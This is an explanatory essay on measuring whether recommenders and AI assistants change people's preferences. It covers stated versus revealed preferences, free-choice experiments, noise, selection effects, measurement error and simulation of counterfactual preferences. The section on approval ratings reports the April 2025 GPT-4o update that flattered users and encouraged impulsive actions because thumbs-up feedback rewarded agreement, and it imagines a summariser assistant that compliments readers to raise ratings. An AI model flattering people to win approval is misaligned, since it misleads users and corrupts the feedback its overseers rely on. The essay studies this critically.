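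These experiments show that an assistant can change what people say even after they stop using it. They measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the change lasts. Williams-Ceci gives three possible explanations: people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the assistant's arguments may be easier to recall. The effect might fade within days if the arguments are easier to recall, but it could last if people infer their opinions from what they wrote, which would resemble the self-herding that Ariely and Norton describe.

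The reading app might ask, "What would you like to see more of?" and suggest "in-depth politics coverage" as the user starts to type. If 30% of users ask for politics without the suggestion and 60% ask for it with the suggestion, the share doubles even though what users wanted beforehand hasn't changed. Recording which suggestions people accept isn't enough to detect this, because suggestions can also influence people who reject them. To detect it, the app has to give a random group of users a blank box, and it shouldn't show them suggestions on the same subject shortly before.

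### Comparing what people say with what they choose

Even when no system has influenced their answers, people can find it hard to put their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with choices in an experiment with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. The researchers asked one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the later choices from the earlier ones, and another to predict them from the written instructions.

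The copy with the earlier choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with the instructions 71%. With no information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time, so choices added 9 percentage points and instructions added 6. Two well-selected earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Results differed widely between people, with choices working better for 46% and instructions for 28%. Among people for whom one method was more accurate, only 56% correctly picked which one, which is not clearly better than chance.

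The experiment favours choices, because it scores both methods by how well they predict further choices. Someone might pick risky bets on impulse and then write a careful instruction to avoid them. Her instruction would score badly even if it were the better guide to what she wants on reflection. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that someone's true preferences may be unclear when the two kinds of evidence conflict.

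Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were given both a user's choices and her instructions. When the two led to different predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two assistants with the same information about a user could therefore act on different estimates of what she prefers.

On social media, users' engagement can conflict with what they say they want. Milli and colleagues compared engagement on Twitter with users' stated preferences. Lerman cites their work as evidence that engagement is not a reliable measure of what people value, and that optimising for it can amplify divisive content while making users less satisfied. When clicks and answers conflict, they can't both be accurate measures of one underlying preference. The conflict doesn't show which is more accurate, and Twitter's users had also formed their stated preferences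 while using the platform.

### Why agreement can mislead

An app can influence both what users choose and what they say they like, so agreement between the two doesn't necessarily confirm either one. Suppose the share of users who open politics stories and the share who say they like them both rise from 30% to 60%. A prominent label on the stories could have caused the first increase, and showing users a high predicted rating could have caused the second.

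A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose that a user's choices and answers each reflect three things:

choices = latent preference + push from the app + error

answers = latent preference + push from the app + a separate error

Suppose the latent preference and each error have a variance of 1 across users, and that all these quantities are uncorrelated. If the app doesn't push anyone, the correlation between choices and answers is 1/2 = 0.5. Now suppose the app promotes politics to some users much more than to others, regardless of taste, so that its push has a variance of 3. The correlation between choices and answers rises to (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 1) = 0.8, but the correlation of each measure with the latent preference falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Because the push affects both choices and answers, it makes them agree more closely while making each a worse measure of what people prefer.

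A platform that checks its predictions against users' ratings has a similar problem. Suppose the app predicts that a reader will rate a story one point higher than she otherwise would. If she sees the prediction and moves 35% of the way towards it, as people did on average with the jokes, the app appears to be wrong by only 0.65 points. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that biased ratings can make a recommender look more accurate than it is.

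AI-written statements of preference are no more independent. Ellis and Huang also had Claude describe each person's preferences from their 13 earlier choices, and these descriptions predicted 73% of later choices, slightly more than people's own instructions did. The descriptions may be useful to an assistant, but they can't confirm preferences inferred from the choices, because they are based only on those choices. If the reading app wrote such a description from a user's clicks in June and she approved it, it would look like a stated preference but would still reflect whatever had influenced her clicks.

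Agreement between two measures is more informative when the app could have influenced only one of them, or when the auditor has randomly switched off its influence on each. If 60% of users prefer politics on an unlabelled test page, and 60% say they prefer it in a survey with no predictions or suggestions, neither the displays nor the suggestions that day can explain the result. Months of earlier exposure still could, for example by changing what users believe.

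### What approval ratings rewarded in a chatbot

Chatbots collect stated preferences on a very large scale by letting users give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

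OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, so the ratings had partly rewarded the model for agreeing with users.

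OpenAI's usual checks before the release didn't reveal the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included both stated and revealed preferences, and the same flattering replies could have improved all of them.

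OpenAI didn't publish the ratings themselves, and it thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, so we can't tell how much the new signal contributed. The episode also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's preferences, since people may have enjoyed agreement all along and just received more of it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with replies that people like at first but later find annoying. But people who rate their long-term satisfaction have used the system for longer, so it has had more time to influence the standards they judge it by.

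Suppose the reading app has an assistant that summarises politics stories. In January, 30% of the ratings on its summaries are thumbs-up. In spring the assistant starts complimenting readers on their questions and agreeing with their opinions, and by June 60% of the ratings are thumbs-up. To find out whether readers have changed, the app's developers can switch a random group back to the January style in June, on stories of similar quality. If 30% of that group's ratings are thumbs-up, the compliments probably explain the rise. If only 15% are, readers may have come to expect praise and now give a thumbs-down to a plain summary they would have liked in January.

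## When noise and selection look like a change of preference

People don't answer the same way every time, even when nothing influences their answers. A reader who rates politics stories 6 out of 10 on Monday may give them a 5 on Thursday, though she likes them as much as before. Across all users, these ups and downs mostly cancel out. They don't when an analyst uses people's choices to decide whose answers or which answers to compare, as psychologists mistakenly did for about fifty years.

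### The free-choice experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in 1956, and researchers have since repeated it with music albums, posters, foods and jobs. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Usually the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers call the sum of the rise and the fall the *spread*.

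For decades, psychologists took spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. The best-known explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up and the bad points of what they chose, so they revise their opinions of both. Another is that people infer their tastes from their own choices, as in Ariely and Norton's self-herding. If either explanation is right, a recommender that gets someone to pick politics over football also makes her like politics a little more.

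Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two items the same rating probably still likes one of them slightly more. Her choice reveals which one. When she rates the items again, with fresh errors, she will probably rate that one higher.

The effect can be large. Suppose the true values of the items to a person follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each rating is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Once we know an item's rating, the remaining uncertainty about its true value has a variance of

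σ² = (1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.2

Two items with the same rating have the same expected value, but their true values differ by 2σ/√π ≈ 0.50 on average. If the person always chooses the better item, her second rating of it will be on average 0.50 higher than her second rating of the other. Her first ratings were equal, so a researcher would find a spread of half a standard deviation although no preference has changed.

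The table shows how the spread divides between the two items, where 0 is the rating of an average item:

| First rating of both items | Average second rating of the chosen item | Average second rating of the rejected item |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1.5 | −0.95 | −1.45 |

Very high first ratings tend to be partly due to chance errors that pushed them up, so the second ratings of those items fall back towards the average. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. In the first row, it hides the chosen item's advantage, and almost all the spread comes from the rejected item's fall. In the last row, almost all the spread comes from the chosen item's rise.

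*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reports the same pattern in simulations of people with fixed preferences. Dissonance theory also predicts this pattern, since people should feel most uncomfortable about rejecting something attractive or choosing something unattractive. The simulated people showed hardly any spread after easy choices, where the items' first ratings clearly differed. Psychologists had counted that as evidence for dissonance too, because an easy choice should cause little discomfort.

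The size of the false effect depends on how much noise there is at each stage:

- **First ratings.** More noise lets items of very different value end up with the same rating. In the calculation above, the spread is 0.27 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.80 if they have a standard deviation of 1.
- **The choice.** More noise makes the choice less informative. If people choose with errors as large as those in their ratings, the spread falls from 0.50 to 0.34, and if they choose at random it disappears.
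- **Second ratings.** Izuma and Murayama report that noise here masks the difference between the items. In the calculation above it leaves the average spread unchanged and only makes it harder to detect. On a ten-point scale, though, large errors would push ratings against the ends and shrink the spread.

Two groups can therefore differ in spread because one answered more carelessly. From an earlier experiment, Izuma and Murayama also estimate that the change measured for an individual in the usual design explains only about 28% of the variation in true preference change.

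### A control group that chooses last

To measure the false effect directly, Chen and Risen asked students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints after the first ranking, and the other half chose only after both rankings. The table shows the average spread in ranks:

| | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
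| First study, 80 students | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study, 100 students | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The students in the last column hadn't yet chosen when they ranked the prints for the second time, so the choice can't have caused their spread. In the first study, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Those students made twelve choices and expected to get only one of the chosen posters, so choosing may have caused them little discomfort. In the second study, students knew they would get the print they chose, and the difference came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

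Many earlier experiments also had a control group whose members never made the choice. Researchers compared this group with the people who had chosen their higher-ranked item, and dropped everyone who had chosen the lower-ranked one. In Chen and Risen's first study, that would mean dropping 30% of the people who made their choice after the first ranking and before the second. Their second rankings were likely to move the other way, and similar people would remain in the control group. When Chen and Risen analysed their own data like this, they found a statistically significant "effect" of choosing.

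The error can also arise when researchers observe only choices. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and the third one. Only 37% chose the sticker they had rejected. In a control group that received the first sticker at random, 53% chose the equivalent sticker. The 37% figure could have arisen even if rejecting a sticker did not make children like it less. If a child prefers sticker A to sticker B, her full ranking is ABC, ACB or CAB, and she prefers B to C only in the first. If all three rankings are equally likely, a third of the children would choose B without any change in preference, which is close to the observed 37%.

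An analyst of the reading app's logs could easily make the same mistake. Someone who chooses a politics story over a cooking story, and the next day chooses a football story over another cooking story, may never have liked cooking much.

### What survived the critique

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that noise always produces positive spread. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that the proof is wrong. It assumes that if the first ratings of two items differ by some amount, the second ratings will differ by the same amount on average. But part of the first difference is usually error, which doesn't recur in the second ratings.

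In the calculation above, when two ratings are 2 apart, the true difference averages only 1.6. If people choose the item they truly prefer, the spread is then about −0.37, so the chosen item's rating falls relative to the rejected item's although nobody's preferences have changed. But Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the spread is positive when the first ratings are equal. They assume that ratings are right on average, that choices tend to follow preferences, that errors at different stages are independent, and that equal ratings don't always mean exact indifference.

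They accept that the usual design is flawed, but argue that the evidence from it is still informative as a whole. They say that if noise were the only cause, some studies should have found negative spread, and almost none did. This argument is limited because, as they acknowledge, most studies used items with similar ratings. In the calculation above, noise alone keeps the spread positive until the first ratings are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Chen and Risen's control groups also had positive spread without any effect of choice.

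Better evidence comes from experiments that avoid this problem. In one that Izuma and Murayama describe, people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen showed only nonsense strings, so their choices could not reflect their tastes. Afterwards, they still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had picked for them.

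Izuma and Murayama combined four results from corrected designs and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the uncorrected experiment. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) gave the most comprehensive estimate in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They analysed 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that unpublished null results explained it. So choosing does seem to affect how people rate things, though by less than psychologists had thought.

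Part of that effect fades quickly. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, asked people to rate pairs of snacks on a 100-point scale while choosing between them. The gap in favour of the chosen snack was wider than in the initial ratings, by 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in another. When people rated the snacks again afterwards, only about 2 points of this increase remained in either group. Lee and Holyoak used simulations to rule out noise as the whole explanation, but noise may have exaggerated the fall. In the group with the 6.5-point increase, the "chosen" snack was simply the one rated higher at that moment, so a random error could raise a snack's rating enough for it to count as chosen, then be absent from the next rating.

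It is less clear whether the effect extends from ratings to later choices. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested this by having participants choose between gambles for real money. A typical target gamble paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. One random group first chose between each target and an obviously worse gamble, while another chose between each target and an obviously better one. This led the first group to choose the targets and the second to reject them, without revealing anything about their taste for risk. Everyone then chose between each target and a new gamble that was neither obviously better nor obviously worse.

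Among the 586 people who had always taken the obviously better gamble, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had earlier rejected them. A separate group that had never seen the targets averaged 6.06. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

This doesn't contradict the result for ratings. An obvious choice involves no trade-off, so it shouldn't cause dissonance. A gamble with stated odds and prizes also leaves less room for vague impressions than a holiday or a painting does. Opening a news story is probably somewhere in between. It often means giving up another story, but the stakes are low and readers may soon forget what they passed over.

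### Selecting users by what they did

Companies routinely use past behaviour to decide which users to study, and this alone can make the reading app's figures rise from 30% to 60%. Suppose every user has a 60% chance of opening a politics story on any visit, in both January and June. Over ten visits in January, about 4 in 100 users will open exactly three politics stories by chance. A product team labels these users "light politics readers", gives them a redesigned politics page, and finds that by June the share of visits on which they open politics has risen from 30% to 60%. The team would have seen the same rise without the redesign, even though the redesign appears to have doubled these users' interest.

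Real users differ in their tastes, which makes the error smaller. Suppose users' true chances of opening politics follow a beta distribution (a common assumption for percentages) with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Those who opened politics on three of ten visits in January will open it on about 40% of visits in June, and those who opened it on nine of ten will fall to about 80%. An auditor who followed both groups might conclude that the app was making its readers more alike, although nobody had changed and the average for all users was still 60%.

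Selecting stories or topics by their results causes the same problem. If editors investigate the topic with the most surprising rise in clicks, its clicks will probably fall afterwards whatever they do.

### Stable taste or the effect of earlier choices

Suppose also that, in the logs, 60% of users who opened politics on one visit open it again on the next, compared with 30% of those who opened something else. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gave economists the standard names for the two possible explanations. *Heterogeneity* means that people differ in stable ways, so those who like politics keep opening it. *State dependence* means that a person's past choices change her later ones, so opening one politics story makes her more likely to open another.

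Either can produce these figures exactly. In one possible population, all users are alike, and their chance of opening politics is 60% if they opened it last time and 30% if they didn't. In another, half the users open politics on 70% of visits and half on 16%, regardless of what they did before. The table shows the share who open politics on their next visit:

| What the user opened before | All users alike, but the last choice matters | Two fixed groups, and the last choice doesn't matter |
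|---|---|---|
| Politics last time | 60% | 60% |
| Something else last time | 30% | 30% |
| Politics on both of the last two visits | 60% | 67% |
| Something else, then politics | 60% | 49% |

Sequences of three visits can distinguish the two populations, although pairs can't. But real users' interest may build up over several visits, in which case users who start out alike could also be more likely to open politics after two politics stories than after one. Keane (1997), in *Modeling Heterogeneity and State Dependence in Consumer Choice Behavior*, notes that no method can separate the two explanations without assumptions about the form of the model. He also warns that an analyst who ignores differences in taste will find an effect of past choices that isn't there, and one who ignores the effect of past choices will exaggerate the differences in taste.

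Adding each user's previous choices to the model as a control doesn't isolate the effect of those choices, because they also partly reflect the user's tastes. In research on married women's employment, Nakamura and Nakamura (1985) quote Heckman's finding that models built in this ad hoc way give "exceedingly poor" forecasts. Conclusions can also depend on what the model assumes about noise. As *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* recounts, most economists had agreed that stable differences between women were very important in explaining why they stayed in or out of work. Then in 1999 Hyslop allowed the random errors to be correlated over time, and those differences became much less important.

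Logs also often begin after the user has started making choices, so the first recorded choice may already reflect months of earlier ones. Using simulations and data on shoppers, *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) found that popular ways of handling this missing history can bias the estimated effect of past choices by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5.

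Past choices do seem to affect later ones in some markets. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, found that shoppers tended to buy the same brands of margarine and orange juice again, even after flexible adjustments for differences in taste. This doesn't show that a purchase changes what people like. Dubé and colleagues consider loyalty, which would be a change of preference, but also learning about the product and the effort of searching for another. A recommender adds another possible explanation, because it changes the next page after a click. The Netflix model described earlier left this question open.

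### Checks for false change

The reading app could copy Chen and Risen's control group. It would ask users to rate politics and football in January and June. A random half would choose between the two in March, and the other half would choose only after the June ratings. If the spread is 0.50 in both halves, the choice had no effect. If it is 0.70 in the half that chose in March and 0.50 in the other, choosing probably added 0.20.

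But this comparison may understate the effect over several months. If some users' tastes drift during the spring for unrelated reasons, a choice made in June will match the June ratings better than one made in March, which adds spread to the control group. Izuma and Murayama raise a similar concern about a study that measured the effect of choice after three years. Its control choices were also made three years later, when the amount of noise may have been different.

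A second baseline measurement avoids the need for a choice after the final ratings. Suppose users rate politics and football twice in January, choose between them in March, and rate them again in June. The analyst selects the users whose *first* ratings of the two topics were equal. If nobody changes, these users' second January ratings will already differ by 0.50 in favour of the topic they later choose, and their June ratings will differ by the same amount. The analyst should therefore measure change from the second ratings. Averaging several first ratings is less effective, because even four of them leave a false spread of 0.27.

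This works only if the errors in the second ratings are unrelated to the choice. If users rate and choose on the same day, a passing mood could affect both, which would make their liking for the chosen topic seem to fall. The product team can use the same method with its "light politics readers" by selecting them based on their first ten visits in January and measuring their baseline over the next ten. In the example where all users are alike, that baseline would already be 60%.

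To find out whether earlier choices affect later ones, the app can randomise what people see. On one visit, it shows a random half of users a page without politics, and on the next visit it shows everyone the same kind of ordinary page. If stable tastes explain the pattern in the logs, 43% of both halves will open politics on the second visit. If the last choice matters, and having no politics to open has the same effect as passing it over, 43% of the users who had the option on the first visit will open politics on the second, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

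The analyst has to compare everyone in each half, including people who saw politics and ignored it. Comparing only those who opened it with everyone in the other half would repeat the original error, because the people who chose to open it already liked politics more.

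## How measurement error adds to the uncertainty about an unseen alternative

Suppose the reading app has made all of these checks, and the share of users who prefer politics to football still rises from 30% in January to 60% in June. An election campaign ran through the same months. To find the app's own effect, an analyst has to estimate what the share would have been in June under a baseline, such as a newest-first feed. Suppose a model puts it at 40%:

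estimated effect = measured preference under the app − estimated preference under the baseline = 60% − 40% = 20 points

Both figures contain errors, so the estimate differs from the true effect:

estimated effect = true effect + (bias under the app − bias under the baseline) + noise − extrapolation error

*Bias* shifts measurements in one direction, as a label does. *Noise* can shift them in either direction and shrinks as the number of users grows. *Extrapolation error* is the amount by which the model overstates the preference users would have had under the baseline. It arises because nobody used the newest-first feed that spring, so the analyst has to predict its results from other policies, people or periods. A sample ten times larger would remove about two-thirds of the noise and leave the other errors unchanged.

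### When the biases cancel

A measurement bias that is equal under both policies cancels out when one policy's average outcome is subtracted from the other's. *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction* (2019) describes the measured outcome in each group of a medical trial as the true outcome plus an error, whose average and spread can differ between the groups. If the average errors differ, the estimated effect is off by that difference.

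A recommender usually differs from its baseline in the options it offers, how it presents them and what it leads people to believe. All of these distort measurements of preferences, so we should expect the bias under the recommender to differ from the bias under the baseline.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. It re-analysed an audit of an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate their medical need. Among patients outside a special care programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those who didn't have it, and missed 39% of those who did. Among patients in the programme, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision may have raised the enrolled patients' costs, whatever their need. If half the patients in each group truly had high need, cost would put the share at 49% outside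 the programme and 76% inside it, so the programme would seem to make people sicker.

The same arithmetic can produce the app's 30% and 60%. Suppose 30% of users would prefer politics to football in June under either policy, and the analyst assumes that users prefer whichever story they open:

| | Newest-first feed | The app |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer football but open politics | 3% | 45% |
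| Users who prefer politics but open football | 7% | 5% |
| Share of all users who open politics | 30% | 60% |

An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true share by subtracting the first rate from the measured share and dividing the result by one minus the sum of the two rates. For the app, this gives (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.50) = 30%. But dividing by 0.5 doubles the noise in the measured share. The result also depends on the error rates being right. An analyst who thinks the first rate is 40% instead of 45% gets 36%.

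Guerdan and colleagues developed a method that jointly corrects for measurement error and the effect of the treatment. In their experiments, models that corrected for only one were unreliable. Their method needs the error rates for each group, and estimating those rates requires further assumptions about how the measure relates to the truth. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem either. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) points out that a treatment can make an outcome easier or harder to detect, even in a trial where nobody knows who received it.

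The same display can bias two measurements by different amounts. Suppose politics stories carry a label under both policies, and the label adds 1.25 to the log-odds of opening one. If 30% of users would open politics stories without the label under the baseline and 60% would under the app, the label raises these shares to 60% and 84%. The measured difference is then 24 points instead of the true 30, because the same increase in log-odds adds fewer points to a share that is already high.

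Showing everyone the same unlabelled test page removes biases of this kind, but not changes in how people respond to the page or use a rating scale. Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest comparing people's actions in a fixed decision context when their preferences are hidden.

### How the uncertainties add up

In the example, the measured share rises by 30 points and the estimated baseline share by 10. If each figure could be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, the true rise is between 20 and 40 points for the measured share and between 0 and 20 for the baseline. The app's effect could then be as small as 20 − 20 = 0 points or as large as 40 − 0 = 40, which is more than the 30-point rise that was measured.

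This range is correct if the 10 points are a limit on how wrong each figure could be, as with Wang's bounds when menus follow tastes. If they are margins of error from two independent samples, large errors in opposite directions are unlikely, and the combined margin is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points. The range is then 6 to 34 points, which excludes zero. An analyst who treats a possible bias as sampling noise will therefore be too confident that the app had an effect.

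The range is narrower when the two rises share errors, because shared errors cancel when the analyst subtracts one rise from the other. Suppose the analyst calculates both rises from the same January figure, and that figure is 5 points too low. Both rises are then 5 points too large, and the effect is unchanged. But if the baseline rise comes from a separate source, such as a survey of people who don't use the app, the January error affects only one of the rises and carries over into the effect.

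Another useful check is to work out how large a bias would explain the entire result. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) aims to make this check more common. Here, the app would have to inflate the measured share by 20 points more than the baseline does. In the table above, the difference was 30 points.

### Finding out which users changed

An auditor may also want to know which users the app has changed most. This depends on the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the app measures each user's liking for politics in January and June. Each set of scores has a reliability of 0.8, and the correlation between them is 0.7. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the usual formula for the reliability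 of the difference:

reliability of the difference = (0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7) / (2 − 2 × 0.7) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

Suppose the January and June scores have a correlation of 0.7, and each set has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error. Subtracting one set from the other removes most of the real differences between users, because people who liked politics in January mostly still do in June. It doesn't remove the errors, whose variances add up to 0.4. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6, so two-thirds of it is error. If one user's score rises by 3 points more than the average, the best guess is that her liking for politics rose by only 1 point more.

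The formula assumes that scores are equally spread out both times and that the two errors are unrelated. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that these assumptions make measures of change look worse than they often are. The table keeps the reliabilities at 0.8 and the correlation at 0.7, but relaxes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Reliability of the difference |
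|---|---|
| Equal spread and unrelated errors | 0.33 |
| June scores have twice the standard deviation of January scores | 0.55 |
| The two errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.67 |

The second row could apply if the app makes some users much keener on politics and puts others off. In the third row, subtracting one score from the other removes the part of the error they share. Williams and Zimmerman think shared errors are likely when two tests are close together in time. Shared errors could also arise when one of the scores is an estimate of the same user's June preference under the baseline. If a model overestimates how much she liked politics to begin with, both of her June estimates may be too high.

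Better measurement makes the difference between the two scores more reliable, but by less than the formula seems to suggest. As Williams and Zimmerman explain, less noise also raises the correlation between the scores. In this case, raising both reliabilities to 0.9 would raise the correlation from 0.7 to about 0.79, and the reliability of the difference would be 0.53. An analyst who left the correlation at 0.7 would get 0.67.

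The estimate of average change can be accurate even when reliability is low. With 10,000 users, its standard error would be less than 0.01 standard deviations of the original scores. *Beyond classical metrics* describes the extreme case, in which everyone changes by the same amount. Even a perfect measure would then have a reliability that is near zero or undefined, because people would not differ in how much they changed.

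Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*, studied 1,517 students who took a test before and after an educational programme. The changes in their scores distinguished individual students more reliably than they distinguished school districts. Ignoring that students shared teachers made the district results look more reliable than they were. An auditor who compares the app's effect across cities could make the same mistake by ignoring that neighbours read the same local news.

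Mohiyeddini also objects that two measurements show how much people changed but not how the change unfolded over time. Researchers can address this by measuring repeatedly and estimating a separate rate of change for each phase. Suppose interest in politics jumped in the week the app changed its home page and was flat otherwise. The campaign would then be a less likely explanation than if interest had risen steadily since January.

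### Estimating the other June from logs

Taking more measurements of the app's users still gives us no direct evidence about the baseline. Carroll and colleagues tried to learn from past logs how preferences change, and then to simulate users under policies that nobody had deployed. All the earlier work they knew of on preference shifts had assumed that the rules governing those shifts were known.

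In their model, each user has a hidden internal state. It includes her current preferences and whatever else affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects the feed to show her. Three things happen at each step:

1. The recommender shows a *slate*, which is a list of items, based on her earlier slates and choices.
2. She picks an item, with probabilities that depend on her preferences and the slate.
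3. Her internal state changes in a way that depends on her previous state and the slate.

Statisticians call this a *non-homogeneous hidden Markov model*. The state is hidden because the logs contain only slates and choices, and the model is non-homogeneous because the rule for how the state changes depends on the slate.

Carroll and colleagues assume that they know the formula for the second step and try to learn the third. The Baum–Welch algorithm is a standard method for learning both together, but it requires the analyst to know how many dimensions the hidden state has and assumes that the state changes linearly. Carroll and colleagues expected neither condition to hold for real users.

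A neural network takes a user's slates and choices so far and produces a probability distribution over her next preferences. The assumed choice model converts this distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices fit those in the logs, so it requires no direct data on preferences.

A simulation of a new policy, known as a *rollout*, starts with a user's history and repeats a short loop. The network estimates her next preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the choice model samples her choice from it. The slate and the choice are then added to her history. Averaging many rollouts gives an estimate of her preferences at each future step.

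This procedure estimates future preferences, such as what the reading app's users would prefer in December if the app switched to a newest-first feed in June. But by June the app has already influenced them, so the simulation starts from preferences that may have shifted. To find the app's effect since January, the analyst needs the counterfactual preference for June, so the simulation has to start in January.

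Carroll and colleagues use two more networks. One estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and the other simulates how those preferences would have developed under the alternative policy. This loses some information, because the first network recovers only her initial preferences and not the rest of her internal state. Two readers who liked politics equally in January may have expected different things from the feed, so their preferences may have developed differently.

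The researchers' baseline is the random recommender, whose slates always have the same mix of content as the whole catalogue. Since these slates don't depend on what users choose, they could train a network to estimate baseline preferences directly, without simulating any choices. A baseline such as last year's ranking rule would need the full simulation, because it reacts to every click.

### How close the estimates came

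Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Tastes and items were represented as directions on a circle, and users valued an item more the closer it was to their taste. Users' tastes drifted towards the tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used three-quarters for training.

The networks estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change. They still did when the researchers gave the method a somewhat wrong choice model, in which users chose more or less predictably than they really did. Larger mistakes made the results worse. The researchers tested only this type of mistake, so we don't know what would happen if the choice model left out, say, the effect of a label. The counterfactual estimates were somewhat worse than the others. Carroll and colleagues suggest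 that errors in the estimated starting point contributed, as did the need to predict behaviour under a policy that wasn't in the training data.

They then compared the long-run recommender described earlier, which maximised only engagement, with a penalised version. The penalised one maximised the sum of the engagement score and two others, which used the preferences users started with and those they would have had under the random recommender. A recommender that shifts preferences a long way does badly on the last two. The table shows the true scores and those that the learned model estimated:

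| Preferences used for scoring | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Starting preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Preferences under the random recommender | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but put the gap between their sums at 5.96 instead of 9.72. The estimated sum was 2.58 too high for the unpenalised system and 1.18 too low for the penalised one. Because the errors went in opposite directions, subtracting one sum from the other added them together.

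The error is larger in the estimate of how far a system has shifted preferences from the baseline, which Carroll and colleagues calculate by subtracting the third score from the first. For the unpenalised system, the true shift is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58, but the estimated shift is only 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, so an auditor using the learned model would have found less than half of it. For the penalised system, the estimate is too high, at 1.54 instead of 0.71.

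The conditions were also favourable because, in half of the training histories, the recommender showed the same slate as the random baseline 80% of the time, so the training data included plenty of behaviour close to the baseline. A company whose logs come entirely from personalised feeds would have to extrapolate much further. I would trust a method like this to identify a recommender that shifts preferences much more than another does, but not to measure the difference.

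### Accurate predictions from the wrong preferences

An analyst can check predictions of real users' choices but not estimates of their preferences, and different preferences can imply the same choices. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, restricting the estimated preferences to a few smooth peaks on the circle was enough to produce good estimates. The researchers could confirm this because they had created the users and so knew their true preferences.

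Suppose the reading app has put a "top story" label on every politics story since February. One model attributes the rise in openings to the label, and another says that months of exposure have given users a taste for politics:

| | Model with a label effect | Model with changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Open politics in June on the app | 60% | 60% |
| Open politics in June on an unlabelled newest-first feed, used since January | 30% | 30% |
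| Open politics in June on the app, if it removes the label that day | 30% | 60% |
| The app's effect on preferences | None | 30 points |

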